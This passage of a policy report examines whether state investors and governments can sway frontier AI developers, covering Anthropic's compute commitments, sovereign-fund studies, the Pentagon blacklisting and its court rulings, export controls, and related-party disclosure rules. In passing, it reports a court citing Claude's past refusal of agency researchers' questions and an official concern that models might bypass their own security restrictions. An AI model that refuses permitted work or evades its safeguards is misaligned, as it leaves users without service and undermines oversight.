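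| At least $518bn | Six suppliers in an earlier draft, including Broadcom's leases | Reuters |
| $542bn to $567bn | $417bn of agreements, plus capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 | UA.News |
| $782bn to $807bn | Every deal named in the October filing, including leases and estimates | Tom's Hardware |
| $895.4bn | All signed purchase and lease commitments in the November filing | National Law Review |

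The $475 billion covers Google, Amazon, SpaceX, Microsoft and two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Broadcom's leases bring the total to about $637 billion. The chip supply agreement with AMD adds at least $20 billion, and the capacity reserved for later years adds $125 billion to $150 billion. That gives the range of $782 billion to $807 billion.

Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion differs from that range in more than size. It excludes $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might pay under arrangements without a fixed price, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). The excluded amount is close to the combined value of the AMD agreement and the reserved capacity, so it probably consists mostly of those two. Including it would raise the possible total above $1 trillion.

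Without those two items, the named deals total at most $644 billion, using Google's updated figure, so at least $250 billion of the $895.4 billion must come from other contracts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that payments continue until 2045, so some of these contracts may be long property leases. If a state fund partly owns any of the landlords, a list of Anthropic's biggest suppliers would not show it.

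The totals are also a poor guide to how easily Anthropic could leave its contracts. About 80% of the $518 billion total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, and SpaceX's contract makes up most of the rest. Because that contract has an exit clause, its headline value overstates what Anthropic is certain to owe, but the clause also gives SpaceX immediate leverage.

### Anthropic's largest customers

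Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none provided more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Revenue for the period was about $33.2 billion, so the five together spent about $8.3 billion. The company relied less on its biggest customers than in 2025, when, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), two unnamed customers each provided 12%.

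Sales through cloud companies are more concentrated. About 48% of Anthropic's nine-month revenue, or $16 billion, came through its cloud partners. If one partner stopped selling Claude, its customers might stay by buying directly from Anthropic or through another cloud. But moving them would take time, and Anthropic might be in a dispute with the same partner over compute during the move.

A government would have had to spend more than $3.3 billion in nine months to pass the 10% mark. US accounting rules count a foreign government as one customer, and do the same for a group of companies that the seller knows to be under common control. Anthropic's statement that no customer exceeded 10% should therefore cover a state that buys through several companies, if Anthropic knows who controls them.

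## Whether state shareholders and customers change what companies do

A government with leverage over a company may never use it, or may use it and fail. Economists have looked for signs of influence in large samples of companies in which sovereign wealth funds bought shares, and they disagree about how much the funds change those companies. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives more direct evidence about a frontier developer, but in that case the state acted as a customer and a regulator, not as an investor.

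### Studies of sovereign fund investments

Dewenter, Han and Malatesta (2010), in *Firm values and sovereign wealth fund investments*, found that slightly more than half of the companies they studied went through at least one event suggesting that a sovereign wealth fund was monitoring or influencing them. In their main analysis of 227 share purchases and 45 sales, share prices tended to rise when a fund bought and fall when it sold. The rise was largest for medium-sized stakes. This fits their theory that a fund can help a company by supervising its managers and lobbying governments for it, but might take the company's assets for itself if its stake is very large.

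Kotter and Lel (2011), in *Friends or foes?*, concluded that sovereign funds resemble passive institutional investors. They collected 503 investments made between 1980 and 2009 and analysed 417 of them. The funds preferred large companies in financial difficulty. Share prices rose on the news, but the investments had no substantial long-run effect on performance or governance. Profitability fell afterwards, but it fell about as much at similar companies in the same countries and industries.

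The two studies may differ partly because they measured different things. For example, a troubled company might replace its chief executive soon after a fund invests, whether or not the fund wanted the change. A count of changes following investment would include it, but a comparison with similar companies might show nothing unusual.

Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson (2015), in *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount*, compared sovereign funds with private investors. They gathered 1,018 purchases of shares in listed companies by sovereign funds between 1980 and 2012, and 5,975 purchases by private financial firms from the same countries. Their main measure was the abnormal return, which removes the effect of the wider market:

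abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement

Suppose a share normally moves in line with the market. If the market rises 1% on the day a fund announces its purchase and the share rises 3%, the abnormal return is 2%.

| Measure | Sovereign funds | Private investors |
|---|---|---|
| Average stake bought | 8.45% | 22.60% |
| Average abnormal return over three days | 0.84% | 4.82% |
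| Purchases that came with a board seat | 9.05% | 24.69% |
| The same, for foreign companies only | 6.74% | 29.46% |
| The same, for domestic companies only | 30.30% | 22.99% |
| Change in return on assets after three years | −1.76 points | +0.87 points |
| Change in sales growth after three years | −8.89 points | +3.42 points |

For board seats and later performance, the private figures come from a smaller group of purchases that resembled the funds' own.

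Much of the gap in share prices arose because the funds bought smaller stakes in larger, more profitable companies. After allowing for such differences, a gap of 1.31 percentage points remained, which the study called the sovereign wealth fund discount. One explanation the study considered is that investors expect a fund to be too passive to keep managers in check. Another is that they expect it to push a political agenda.

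The evidence favoured politics over passivity as the explanation for the discount. The discount was larger when government-controlled funds bought bigger stakes and when a fund took a board seat. If passivity had been the problem, a board seat should have reduced the discount.

The evidence on later performance is weaker. The three-year comparisons cover only 266 observations for profitability and 189 for sales growth, and the difference in profitability was significant only at the 10% level. Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis of what caused the declines had little explanatory power.

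In the study, sovereign funds took board seats in fewer than 7% of their foreign purchases but about 30% of their domestic ones, where they did so more often than private investors. A Gulf fund's stake in an American AI developer is a foreign purchase, while Bpifrance's stake in Mistral or a future US government stake in OpenAI would be closer to a domestic one. The study therefore gives more reason to expect interference from a developer's own government than from a foreign one.

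The sample includes two of the sovereign funds that have backed American developers, GIC and QIA, along with Temasek and Mubadala, which co-founded MGX.

| Fund | Purchases in the sample | Average stake | Purchases with a board seat | Political control (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QIA | 66 | 10.96% | 9.86% | 3 |
| Mubadala | 16 | 33.84% | None | 2.5 |
| Temasek | 196 | 19.06% | 5.91% | 1 |
| GIC | 102 | 7.01% | 3.74% | 1 |

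The last column measures how far a government could interfere in a fund's decisions, with 3 as the highest score. The scores date from 2008, before MGX existed, and are a poor guide to how the funds work now. But they support treating Singapore's funds differently from the Gulf's, which is consistent with Temasek's own account of its independence.

Most known state holdings in American developers are small, and the study also examined stakes below 5% separately. Share prices fell by 0.55% on average when a sovereign fund bought such a stake and rose by 0.60% when a private investor did. The difference suggests that shareholders saw some disadvantage in even a small sovereign holding, though it does not show what that disadvantage was.

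Funds can reduce such fears by promising not to interfere. *Taming Leviathan* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss, 2019) found that funds from autocratic countries faced a smaller discount when they signalled a passive stance. Amodei asked for the same kind of signal when he made it a condition that Gulf investment in Anthropic be "purely financial".

Liang and Renneboog (2019) looked at conduct more directly in *The Global Sustainability Footprint of Sovereign Wealth Funds*. They followed 24 funds and 7,693 listed companies from 2009 to 2018, using environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores, which rate a company on matters such as pollution, treatment of workers and the quality of its board. The funds tended to buy shares in companies that already had good scores.

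The study used two scandals, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests, to test whether the funds then changed those companies. Each scandal gave investors a new reason to press companies in the affected industries to behave better. If sovereign funds had pressed hard, the scores of companies they part-owned should have improved more than those of other companies, but there was no significant difference. This is evidence that the funds rarely campaign for better environmental or social policies, though they might press harder on a subject their governments care about more.

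### What returns and profits miss

A developer could make an important concession to a government without visibly affecting its share price. For example, if a company worth $1.5 trillion dropped a critical report worth $5 million in reputation, it would lose about 0.0003% of its value, far too little to detect among the daily movements of its shares.

A concession might even raise the share price, for example if a developer removed a safeguard to win a $1 billion contract. Studies that measure political influence by harm to shareholders would miss this case, or count it as a success.

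Lower profits also wouldn't show that a fund had influenced a company's safety policy or public statements. The fund could have reduced profits by insisting on a factory in its home country, without affecting either. The studies by Bortolotti and colleagues and by Kotter and Lel therefore test whether sovereign funds are good shareholders, not whether a developer can still refuse their demands.

The estimated effects are also too small to detect at a company growing as fast as Anthropic. In the 2015 study, each percentage point bought by a politically controlled fund was associated with a 0.34-point fall in the company's sales growth. MGX probably owns between 1.1% and 5% of Anthropic, which would imply a fall of 0.4 to 1.7 points. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026.

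The companies in the samples differ from AI developers in other ways. Only about 6% of the sovereign purchases in the 2015 study were in technology, compared with 30% in finance. All the companies were listed, whereas the funds bought most of their shares in Anthropic and OpenAI while those companies were private and negotiating each round with investors. The studies also cover only shareholdings, not data-centre leases or purchase contracts, which can give a state more leverage than its shares.

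### Investments with a political purpose

Individual cases can show how a state uses an investment. Mubadala disclosed in 2009 that it owned about 0.6% of the American conglomerate General Electric (GE) and said it wanted to become one of the ten largest shareholders. In 2010 the two companies set up a finance business, Mubadala GE Capital, and committed equal amounts of capital to it. Press coverage at the time described the business as central to Abu Dhabi's effort to develop its financial sector and train its citizens.

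The credit-rating agency Moody's later judged the venture weak and only modestly profitable. Bortolotti and colleagues concluded that GE had apparently agreed to the venture in return for Mubadala's capital, putting Abu Dhabi's development goals ahead of its own shareholders' interests. The sequence of events fits that reading but does not prove it, since GE may have expected the business to do better or wanted a way into the Gulf.

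If this reading is right, Mubadala's 0.6% of GE, a smaller holding than MGX's stake in Anthropic, was enough to obtain a joint venture. The votes attached to it could not have forced GE to agree. The leverage more likely came from Mubadala's stated intention to buy more, which is the "soft power" Amodei worried about in 2025. But GE gave Abu Dhabi a business deal, and the case does not show that the same investment would have changed GE's position on, for example, human rights.

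A state that owns most of a company can act more directly. The Kuwait Investment Office held a majority of Grupo Torras, a Spanish conglomerate that collapsed. The office later faced accusations of taking $300 million from the group's reserves to pay for political support during the first Gulf War, mainly through public relations. No state fund is close to having such control over Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX.

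States can also sell investments as punishment. In August 2018, after Canada's foreign ministry called for the release of jailed activists, Saudi Arabia froze new trade and investment with Canada. Saudi state institutions reportedly told their overseas managers to sell Canadian assets. Canada did not withdraw its criticism. Its economy was much larger than the Saudi holdings, and other investors could buy what the Saudis sold. A developer with listed shares and many investors would be in a similar position.

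### The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic

The US government made the best-documented attempt by a state to change a frontier developer's policy. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company supplied Claude Gov, a version of its model for government users.

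Anthropic had already relaxed its rules for the Pentagon. It monitors the commercial version of Claude and can step in when it detects harmful activity, but it can do neither with Claude Gov, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*. The Pentagon also faced fewer limits on how it could use the model, though Anthropic still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

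From autumn 2025, the Pentagon insisted on the right to put Claude Gov to "all lawful uses". Amodei refused to give up the two remaining limits. He argued that AI would let a government learn far more about Americans through mass surveillance, and that Claude Gov was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be extremely serious. He published his concerns in an essay in January 2026.

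At a meeting in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop the government's suppliers from working with it. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would let the government compel Anthropic to provide Claude Gov without restrictions.

Hegseth set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February, and Anthropic publicly refused the day before. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with the company, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). The government normally reserves the supply-chain risk label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

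The Pentagon made the designation formal on 3 March. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), it relied on a procurement statute known as Section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic challenged the use of both laws on 9 March, in separate courts in San Francisco and Washington.

### The court rulings

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions against Anthropic in March and ruled permanently in the company's favour on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it the notice and hearing that the Constitution requires, and exceeded its powers under Section 3252. She rejected a claim based on the separation of powers.

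Lin's main finding was that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them. The government's technical case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). Michael wrote the memo after two of the three actions that Anthropic was challenging. It assumed that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivering them, a claim the government later abandoned.

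She also found that the government had contradicted itself. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company's technology as essential to national security. Officials were also discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model while defending the ban in court.

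In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered Anthropic's case, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

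Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The court also gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, alter it through updates.

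The two courts reached opposite results partly because they applied different laws. FASCSA covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that the law required malice, and the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, agreed. The majority held that the ability to manipulate the product was enough. It did not dispute Lin's view that Section 3252 required a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none.

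But the courts also disagreed about the facts. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic's speech. The appeals court accepted that the speech was legally protected and that the company had suffered harm, but found "no causal connection" between the two, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In its view, Hegseth acted because contract negotiations had failed. On either account, the government imposed a severe penalty after a developer refused to change its safety limits.

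On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Such requests usually fail, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects this one to succeed because, since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases.

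For now, the Pentagon can bar Anthropic's products from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures, including Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic kept both limits. Losing the Pentagon contract alone would have done it little harm, since even the full $200 million was only about 0.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

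The penalty was much larger than the contract. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the court the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before its stock market listing. Anthropic had a reason to give a high estimate, since it was asking the court for relief. But even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the damage the government could have done by cancelling the contract.

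The government could do this because it had authority over companies that wanted to sell to both the Pentagon and Anthropic. A state that owns several of a developer's customers could try something similar by telling them all to leave. Abu Dhabi could tell its state companies to do so, but not an American bank that uses Claude. It therefore probably has much less influence over Anthropic's revenue than Washington does.

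The dispute still affected Anthropic after it listed. On 20 November, when its shares were falling towards their offer price, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two limits at issue in court, so he may have been exaggerating or referring to other terms.

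Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October that the Anthropic ruling could discourage companies from setting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Another developer that saw what happened to Anthropic might leave a limit out of its next government contract without being asked, a form of anticipatory compliance. If so, the government may have influenced Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic.

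### The June export controls

The government got a quicker response when it acted as a regulator. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed restrictions on foreign access, which led Anthropic to withdraw both worldwide.

The administration said it was concerned that the models might bypass their own security restrictions, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. Anthropic publicly disputed the reasons for the order but complied with it. The two sides then agreed on guardrails, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The models had been offline for 18 days, and Mythos 5 at first returned only for selected American organisations, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

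This is a clear example of a state changing what a frontier developer did. Anthropic withdrew products it wanted to sell and accepted conditions for bringing them back. The company warned investors in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

Anthropic responded differently to a customer's terms and an export order because it could lawfully reject the terms and keep selling to everyone else, but could not lawfully ignore the order. More cash or voting control would not have changed that legal obligation.

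The comparison suggests that a foreign state would have most influence over what a developer does within its borders. A Gulf government regulates only its own territory, so it could order OpenAI to change how it operates in Abu Dhabi, but not how it trains a model in Texas. As a shareholder, it has neither the Pentagon's ability to blacklist a company across an industry nor the Commerce Department's legal authority, so it would have to rely on the developer wanting more of its money.

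Neither dispute tests that kind of pressure. GIC, MGX and QIA all held Anthropic shares by the time Hegseth issued his deadline, and no public report shows any of them pushing the company in either direction. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion, so it did not need more money from them while deciding how to respond.

### Evidence about state investors in AI developers

No public evidence shows that a state-linked investor has changed a frontier developer's decisions about safety, research or public statements. The closest case is Anthropic's reversal of its policy on Gulf money, but the company did this to attract new investment, and there is no sign that an existing shareholder asked for it.

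The lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think that no influence exists, because the main investments are less than three years old, most of the agreements are confidential, and most developers publish little about how they make policy decisions. But several of these companies have had hostile press coverage, lawsuits and leaks, including the leak of Amodei's memo about the Gulf, so a crude demand from a state fund would have had some chance of becoming public.

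The strongest evidence would be a record of a request followed by a change. For example, a fund's director might email a developer to object to a report, and the managers who had approved the report might cancel it the next day. Drafts and messages could then show whether the managers had another reason. In the GE case, the stake and the joint venture are public, but no published request connects them.

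A contract could also show that a state investor had bought something besides shares. For example, it might make a fund's next payment conditional on the developer opening an office in the fund's country or providing a model to its government. The evidence would be stronger if the developer had previously refused the same request from a government that was not investing.

Without documents, researchers would have to rely on comparing investing and non-investing governments, ideally both before and after the investment. Suppose a developer publishes reports on governments that misuse its models. In the two years before a fund invests, it publishes six about the fund's country and six about a similar country that never invests. In the next two years it publishes two about the first and five about the second. The estimated effect is the change for the investor's country minus the change for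 the other country:

(2 − 6) − (5 − 6) = −3

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both countries, such as a smaller research team. The result suggests that the investment led to three fewer reports. But the first government may have misused the models less. Chance is also a plausible explanation with numbers this small. If the developer would have published five reports about the country on average, and each arose independently, it would still publish two or fewer by chance about one time in eight.

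Researchers could strengthen the test by combining several developers and investing states. They could also check whether criticism increased again after a fund sold its shares, but that would take years because the funds have mostly been buying.

Documents might settle the question sooner, but a developer that gives in to an investor has little reason to reveal it. The emails between Amodei and Michael became part of a court record because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands and sued. Evidence that a developer had given in would more likely come from an employee, a congressional investigation or a lawsuit about something else.

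## What related-party rules catch and miss

Related-party rules already require companies to disclose some of their deals with people and businesses close to them, because the terms of such deals may reflect the relationship instead of the market. Suppose a developer rents an office from its chief executive's brother for $3 million a year when similar offices cost $1 million. The shareholders lose $2 million a year, and they can object only if they learn who the landlord is.

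Dependence is a different problem, because a developer can pay an unrelated supplier a fair price and still be unable to replace it. If a developer buys 40% of its compute at the market rate from a company it has no other tie to, the developer has no related-party transaction to report. Under IAS 24, the international accounting standard on related parties, a supplier or customer does not become a related party merely because a company depends on it economically.

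The rules could still expose some attempts at influence, though few state-linked companies meet the definition of a related party. A government that wanted a developer's goodwill might rent it a data centre below cost, much as Germany overpaid for Bulgaria's exports in the 1930s. If the landlord counted as a related party, the developer would have to describe the lease, and investors could spot the favour.

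### The American rules

The main American rule is Item 404 of Regulation S-K, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to listed companies and those preparing to list. A company must describe any of its deals above $120,000 in which a "related person" has a material interest, according to the government's online copy of the rule, eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*. Related persons are directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of any class of voting shares, and the close family of all three. The company must name the person, explain the relationship and give the approximate value of the deal and of the person's interest in it. A prospectus for an initial public offering must cover the last three financial years as well as the current one.

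The $120,000 threshold is tiny for a frontier developer. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 56 seconds in the third quarter of 2026. The rules also cover routine contracts. Under SEC staff guidance in PwC's *Section 230. Item 404*, for example, a company must disclose its pension plan management contract if the contract exceeds $120,000 and the managing firm owns more than 5% of the company.

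Item 404 already requires companies to add some amounts together. A "transaction" can be a series of similar deals, so a company cannot avoid the disclosure threshold by splitting one purchase into twelve. For a lease, the company must add up all the payments still due, so a ten-year data-centre lease at $1 billion a year would appear as a $10 billion deal in its first year.

The SEC also takes a broad view of what counts as taking part in a deal. Securities Law Blog's *Related Party Transactions* (2024) describes an enforcement case against the ride-hailing company Lyft. Before Lyft listed in 2019, one of its directors arranged for a shareholder to sell about $424 million of Lyft stock to an investment vehicle, and the vehicle's adviser paid the director millions of dollars. Lyft neither bought nor sold the shares, but it approved the sale and negotiated some of the terms. The SEC decided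 that Lyft should have disclosed the director's interest, and the company paid a $10 million penalty. A developer that helped a state fund buy shares from an existing holder could have the same duty to disclose, but only if a related person stood to gain.

The rules have exceptions that matter for state-linked companies. A company need not disclose a deal if competitive bidding set the price, or if a public utility provides the service at rates fixed under law or government authority. The utility exception makes sense for a rule about unfair prices, since a utility that must follow an official tariff has little room to do favours. But electricity may be harder to replace than anything else a data centre buys, and a government that owned the utility and also set its rates could use the tariff itself to do a favour.

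Item 404 also does not require companies to report loans involving a holder of more than 5%. A related person's interest in a deal does not count if it comes only from a seat on the other company's board, ownership of less than 10% of that company, or both.

ASC 850, the American accounting standard on related parties, requires companies to disclose material dealings with those parties in the notes to their financial statements. Related parties include managers, affiliated companies and owners of more than 10% of the votes. They also include any party that can influence a company's management or operating policies so significantly that the company might be unable to pursue its own separate interests. Companies can describe the terms of these dealings as equivalent to an ordinary market deal only if they can substantiate it.

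The influence test in ASC 850 is closer to the critics' idea of dependence than a fixed percentage would be. A state fund with 1% of a developer might count as a related party if a financing agreement let it veto the location of new data centres. But ordinary bargaining power is usually not enough, and the developer itself first decides whether an investor meets the test, before its auditor reviews that decision. A company that has publicly denied being influenced by any investor is unlikely to report such influence in its accounts.

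### IAS 24 and its exemption for governments

IAS 24 applies in most large economies outside the United States. Under this standard, a shareholder is related to a company if it controls the company, shares control of it or has significant influence over it. Accountants presume that a shareholder with 20% or more of the votes has significant influence, though a smaller holder can have it too, for instance through a board seat.

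Once a government passes that threshold, the standard covers more related parties than Item 404 does. Suppose a state owns 25% of a developer through its sovereign fund and also controls a telecoms company that rents the developer a data centre. The telecoms company is a related party of the developer because the same state has an interest in both, even if the fund owns no part of the telecoms company.

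However, the standard exempts a company related to a government from the usual detailed disclosures about its dealings with that government or with the government's other companies. In the IFRS Foundation's *Illustrative Examples*, Government G controls six companies. One of them, Entity A, can use the exemption for its dealings with G and the other five, but not for a deal with a manager of one of those companies who is a related party.

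The exemption dates from 2009. The standard's previous version, from 2003, gave state-controlled companies no relief, which caused particular trouble in countries such as China, where the state owns much of the economy. A state steelmaker there might buy electricity from one state company, borrow from a second and send its goods on a third company's trains. If one government controlled 500 companies, each had to check its dealings with the 499 others, even though most of those deals were at ordinary prices.

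In place of the full disclosures, the company must name the government, explain the relationship, and give the nature and amount of each individually significant deal. It must also give some indication of how large the other deals are in total. The International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the standard, wanted to tell readers that such deals had happened and show their extent, according to its reasoning as reproduced by Better Regulation. It did not intend companies to identify every government-related entity or quantify every deal.

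The indication can be in words instead of numbers, so a developer part-owned by a state could report that it bought "a large part" of its electricity and cloud services from companies under the same government, without naming them or giving a total. That would warn an investor about prices, but the investor couldn't use it to calculate a concentration index.

### Adding up deals over twelve months

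Some rules go further than Item 404 and add up separate deals with a related party over a year, so that a company can't avoid scrutiny by splitting a large deal into small ones.

Hong Kong's stock exchange calls related parties "connected persons". They include anyone with at least 10% of a company's votes and many companies in that shareholder's group. The exchange compares each deal with the listed company's assets, revenue and market value. In general, a deal below 0.1% on these measures is exempt, one between 0.1% and 5% requires a public announcement, and one of 5% or more also needs the approval of shareholders who have no interest in it. The exchange can treat several deals as one if they took place within 12 months and were with the same party or with parties connected to one another.

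Suppose a state-owned investment company holds 12% of a developer listed in Hong Kong. Over ten months the developer signs four contracts with the investor's subsidiaries, each equal to 1.5% on the exchange's measures. No single contract would need a shareholder vote, but together they come to 6%, so the exchange could require one. If the investor held only 9% and had no other connection with the developer, the contracts would not count as connected deals and would not be added together, even though the developer would owe the same money to the same companies.

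This example could become relevant to the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Hong Kong exchange also makes an exception for government and does not normally treat Chinese government bodies as connected persons. The exception does not cover bodies that run commercial businesses, so the city-owned investment companies that bought into Zhipu could still count as connected persons if their holdings were large enough.

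Article 9c of the EU Shareholder Rights Directive applies to EU companies listed on the bloc's regulated markets. It uses the definition of a related party in the international accounting standards, so it starts with the same ownership tests as IAS 24. Companies must announce material deals with related parties by the time they conclude them, and either the board or the shareholders must approve them. Each member state decides what is material, and Germany, for example, set the threshold at 1.5% of a company's fixed and current assets. Smaller deals with the same related party count together if the company made them within 12 months or one financial year.

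Article 9c has two limits that matter for state investors. It refers to deals with "the same related party", so purchases from two companies owned by one government might not be added together. Member states can also exempt ordinary business on normal market terms. Renting compute is ordinary business for an AI developer, so a listed European developer could depend heavily on compute rented from a state investor without having to announce the lease under this rule.

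| Rule | When a shareholder counts as related | Deals covered | Addition of separate deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 404 (US) | More than 5% of a voting class | Above $120,000, with exceptions | Similar deals in a series |
| ASC 850 (US) | More than 10% of the votes, or significant influence | Material deals | None over a set period |
| IAS 24 | Control, joint control or significant influence, presumed from 20% of the votes | Material deals, with less detail for government-related companies | Smaller government-related deals can be described together |
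| Hong Kong listing rules | At least 10% of the votes | Usually from 0.1% on the exchange's size measures | Over 12 months |
| EU Article 9c | Same as IAS 24 | Those each member state defines as material | Over 12 months or a financial year |

### What SpaceX and Anthropic disclosed

The related parties named in press accounts of SpaceX's prospectus are Elon Musk's other companies. According to Reuters figures cited by NextWaveWire (2026), SpaceX and xAI bought about $650 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025. Tesla also owned nearly 19 million SpaceX shares after investing $2 billion. It counts as a related party because Musk runs both companies. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists him as chief executive and chairman, which makes him a related person regardless of how many shares he owns.

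The same prospectus described Anthropic's compute contract with SpaceX, then worth $15 billion a year. That is about 23 times the Tesla purchases and equal to 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Nothing known about Anthropic makes it a related party of SpaceX. SpaceX disclosed the contract because investors needed to know about such a large source of income.

None of the accounts mentions a state-linked investor among SpaceX's related parties. HUMAIN's stake was far too small to qualify. SpaceX could therefore leave HUMAIN's planned data centre with xAI out of its related-party disclosures, even though HUMAIN is a shareholder as well as a business partner. The sizes of the other Gulf holdings are mostly unknown, so it is harder to be certain whether they qualify.

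Anthropic's related persons include its founders, other executives and directors. Financial Express reported that the company's prospectus recorded a director's interest in buying up to $3 million of shares with his wife through a trust. But GIC could remain unnamed because it held less than 5%, although Chong's *'IPO and beyond'* put its stake at about $15 billion at the IPO price, about 5,000 times the director's possible purchase.

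A board seat can bring a smaller investor within the rule. Yasmin Razavi, an Anthropic director, is a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. She disclaims ownership of the shares held by Spark's funds, but she helps manage several of them, so Anthropic would probably have to report a deal in which those funds had a substantial interest. Spark's holding was worth about $7 billion before the IPO, less than GIC's, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). No state fund is known to have a representative on Anthropic's board.

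Amazon and Google have large shareholdings in Anthropic but fall outside the 5% test, because Item 404 applies it only to voting shares and both companies hold only Class N stock. Amazon also has convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. If it converted them all, it would own 23.6% of Anthropic and still have no ordinary votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). NDTV Profit reports that Amazon has neither a director nor an observer on the board.

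Amazon might qualify under ASC 850's influence test instead. American accounting guidance lists technological dependence and large transactions between two companies among the signs of significant influence, and Anthropic has both with Amazon. Press coverage of the filing does not establish whether Anthropic classed Amazon or Google as a related party in its accounts.

Investors learned about these relationships anyway. Anthropic disclosed its minimum spending with both companies in its prospectus and warned that their several roles create conflicts it would find "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It also said moving its work to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Other rules require a company to disclose contracts and risks this large. A state's smaller contracts might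 never reach that size individually, so a rule based on the relationship would be more necessary.

### A fund below the threshold

GIC is an example of a state investor with several ties to Anthropic but a small shareholding. On 10 August 2026, GIC, Anthropic and the Australian-owned fund manager Macquarie Asset Management set up Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop data centres, at first mainly in the United States, and lease them to Anthropic for long periods (Macquarie 2026). GIC and funds managed by Macquarie will own Theseus and provide most of the equity for each site, according to *Anthropic, Macquarie Asset Management, and GIC Announce Strategic Partnership*.

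GIC is therefore both a shareholder and a landlord. It has also invested in Ode, a company that helps businesses deploy Anthropic's technology. Chris Emanuel, who heads GIC's technology investments, wrote in November that the partnership had grown "well beyond the cheque", Chong reported. GIC had also introduced Anthropic's managers to senior business leaders and helped the company expand abroad.

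GIC's shareholding alone does not make it a related person. A stake worth $15 billion at the IPO price of $83 is about 180 million shares. The founders' holdings imply that Anthropic has about 7.4 billion Class A shares, so GIC has roughly 2.4% of the class, assuming all its shares are Class A. To pass 5%, it would need more than 370 million shares, worth about $31 billion at the IPO price. MGX's minimum holding of about 206 million shares, or 2.8% of the class, is also below 5%.

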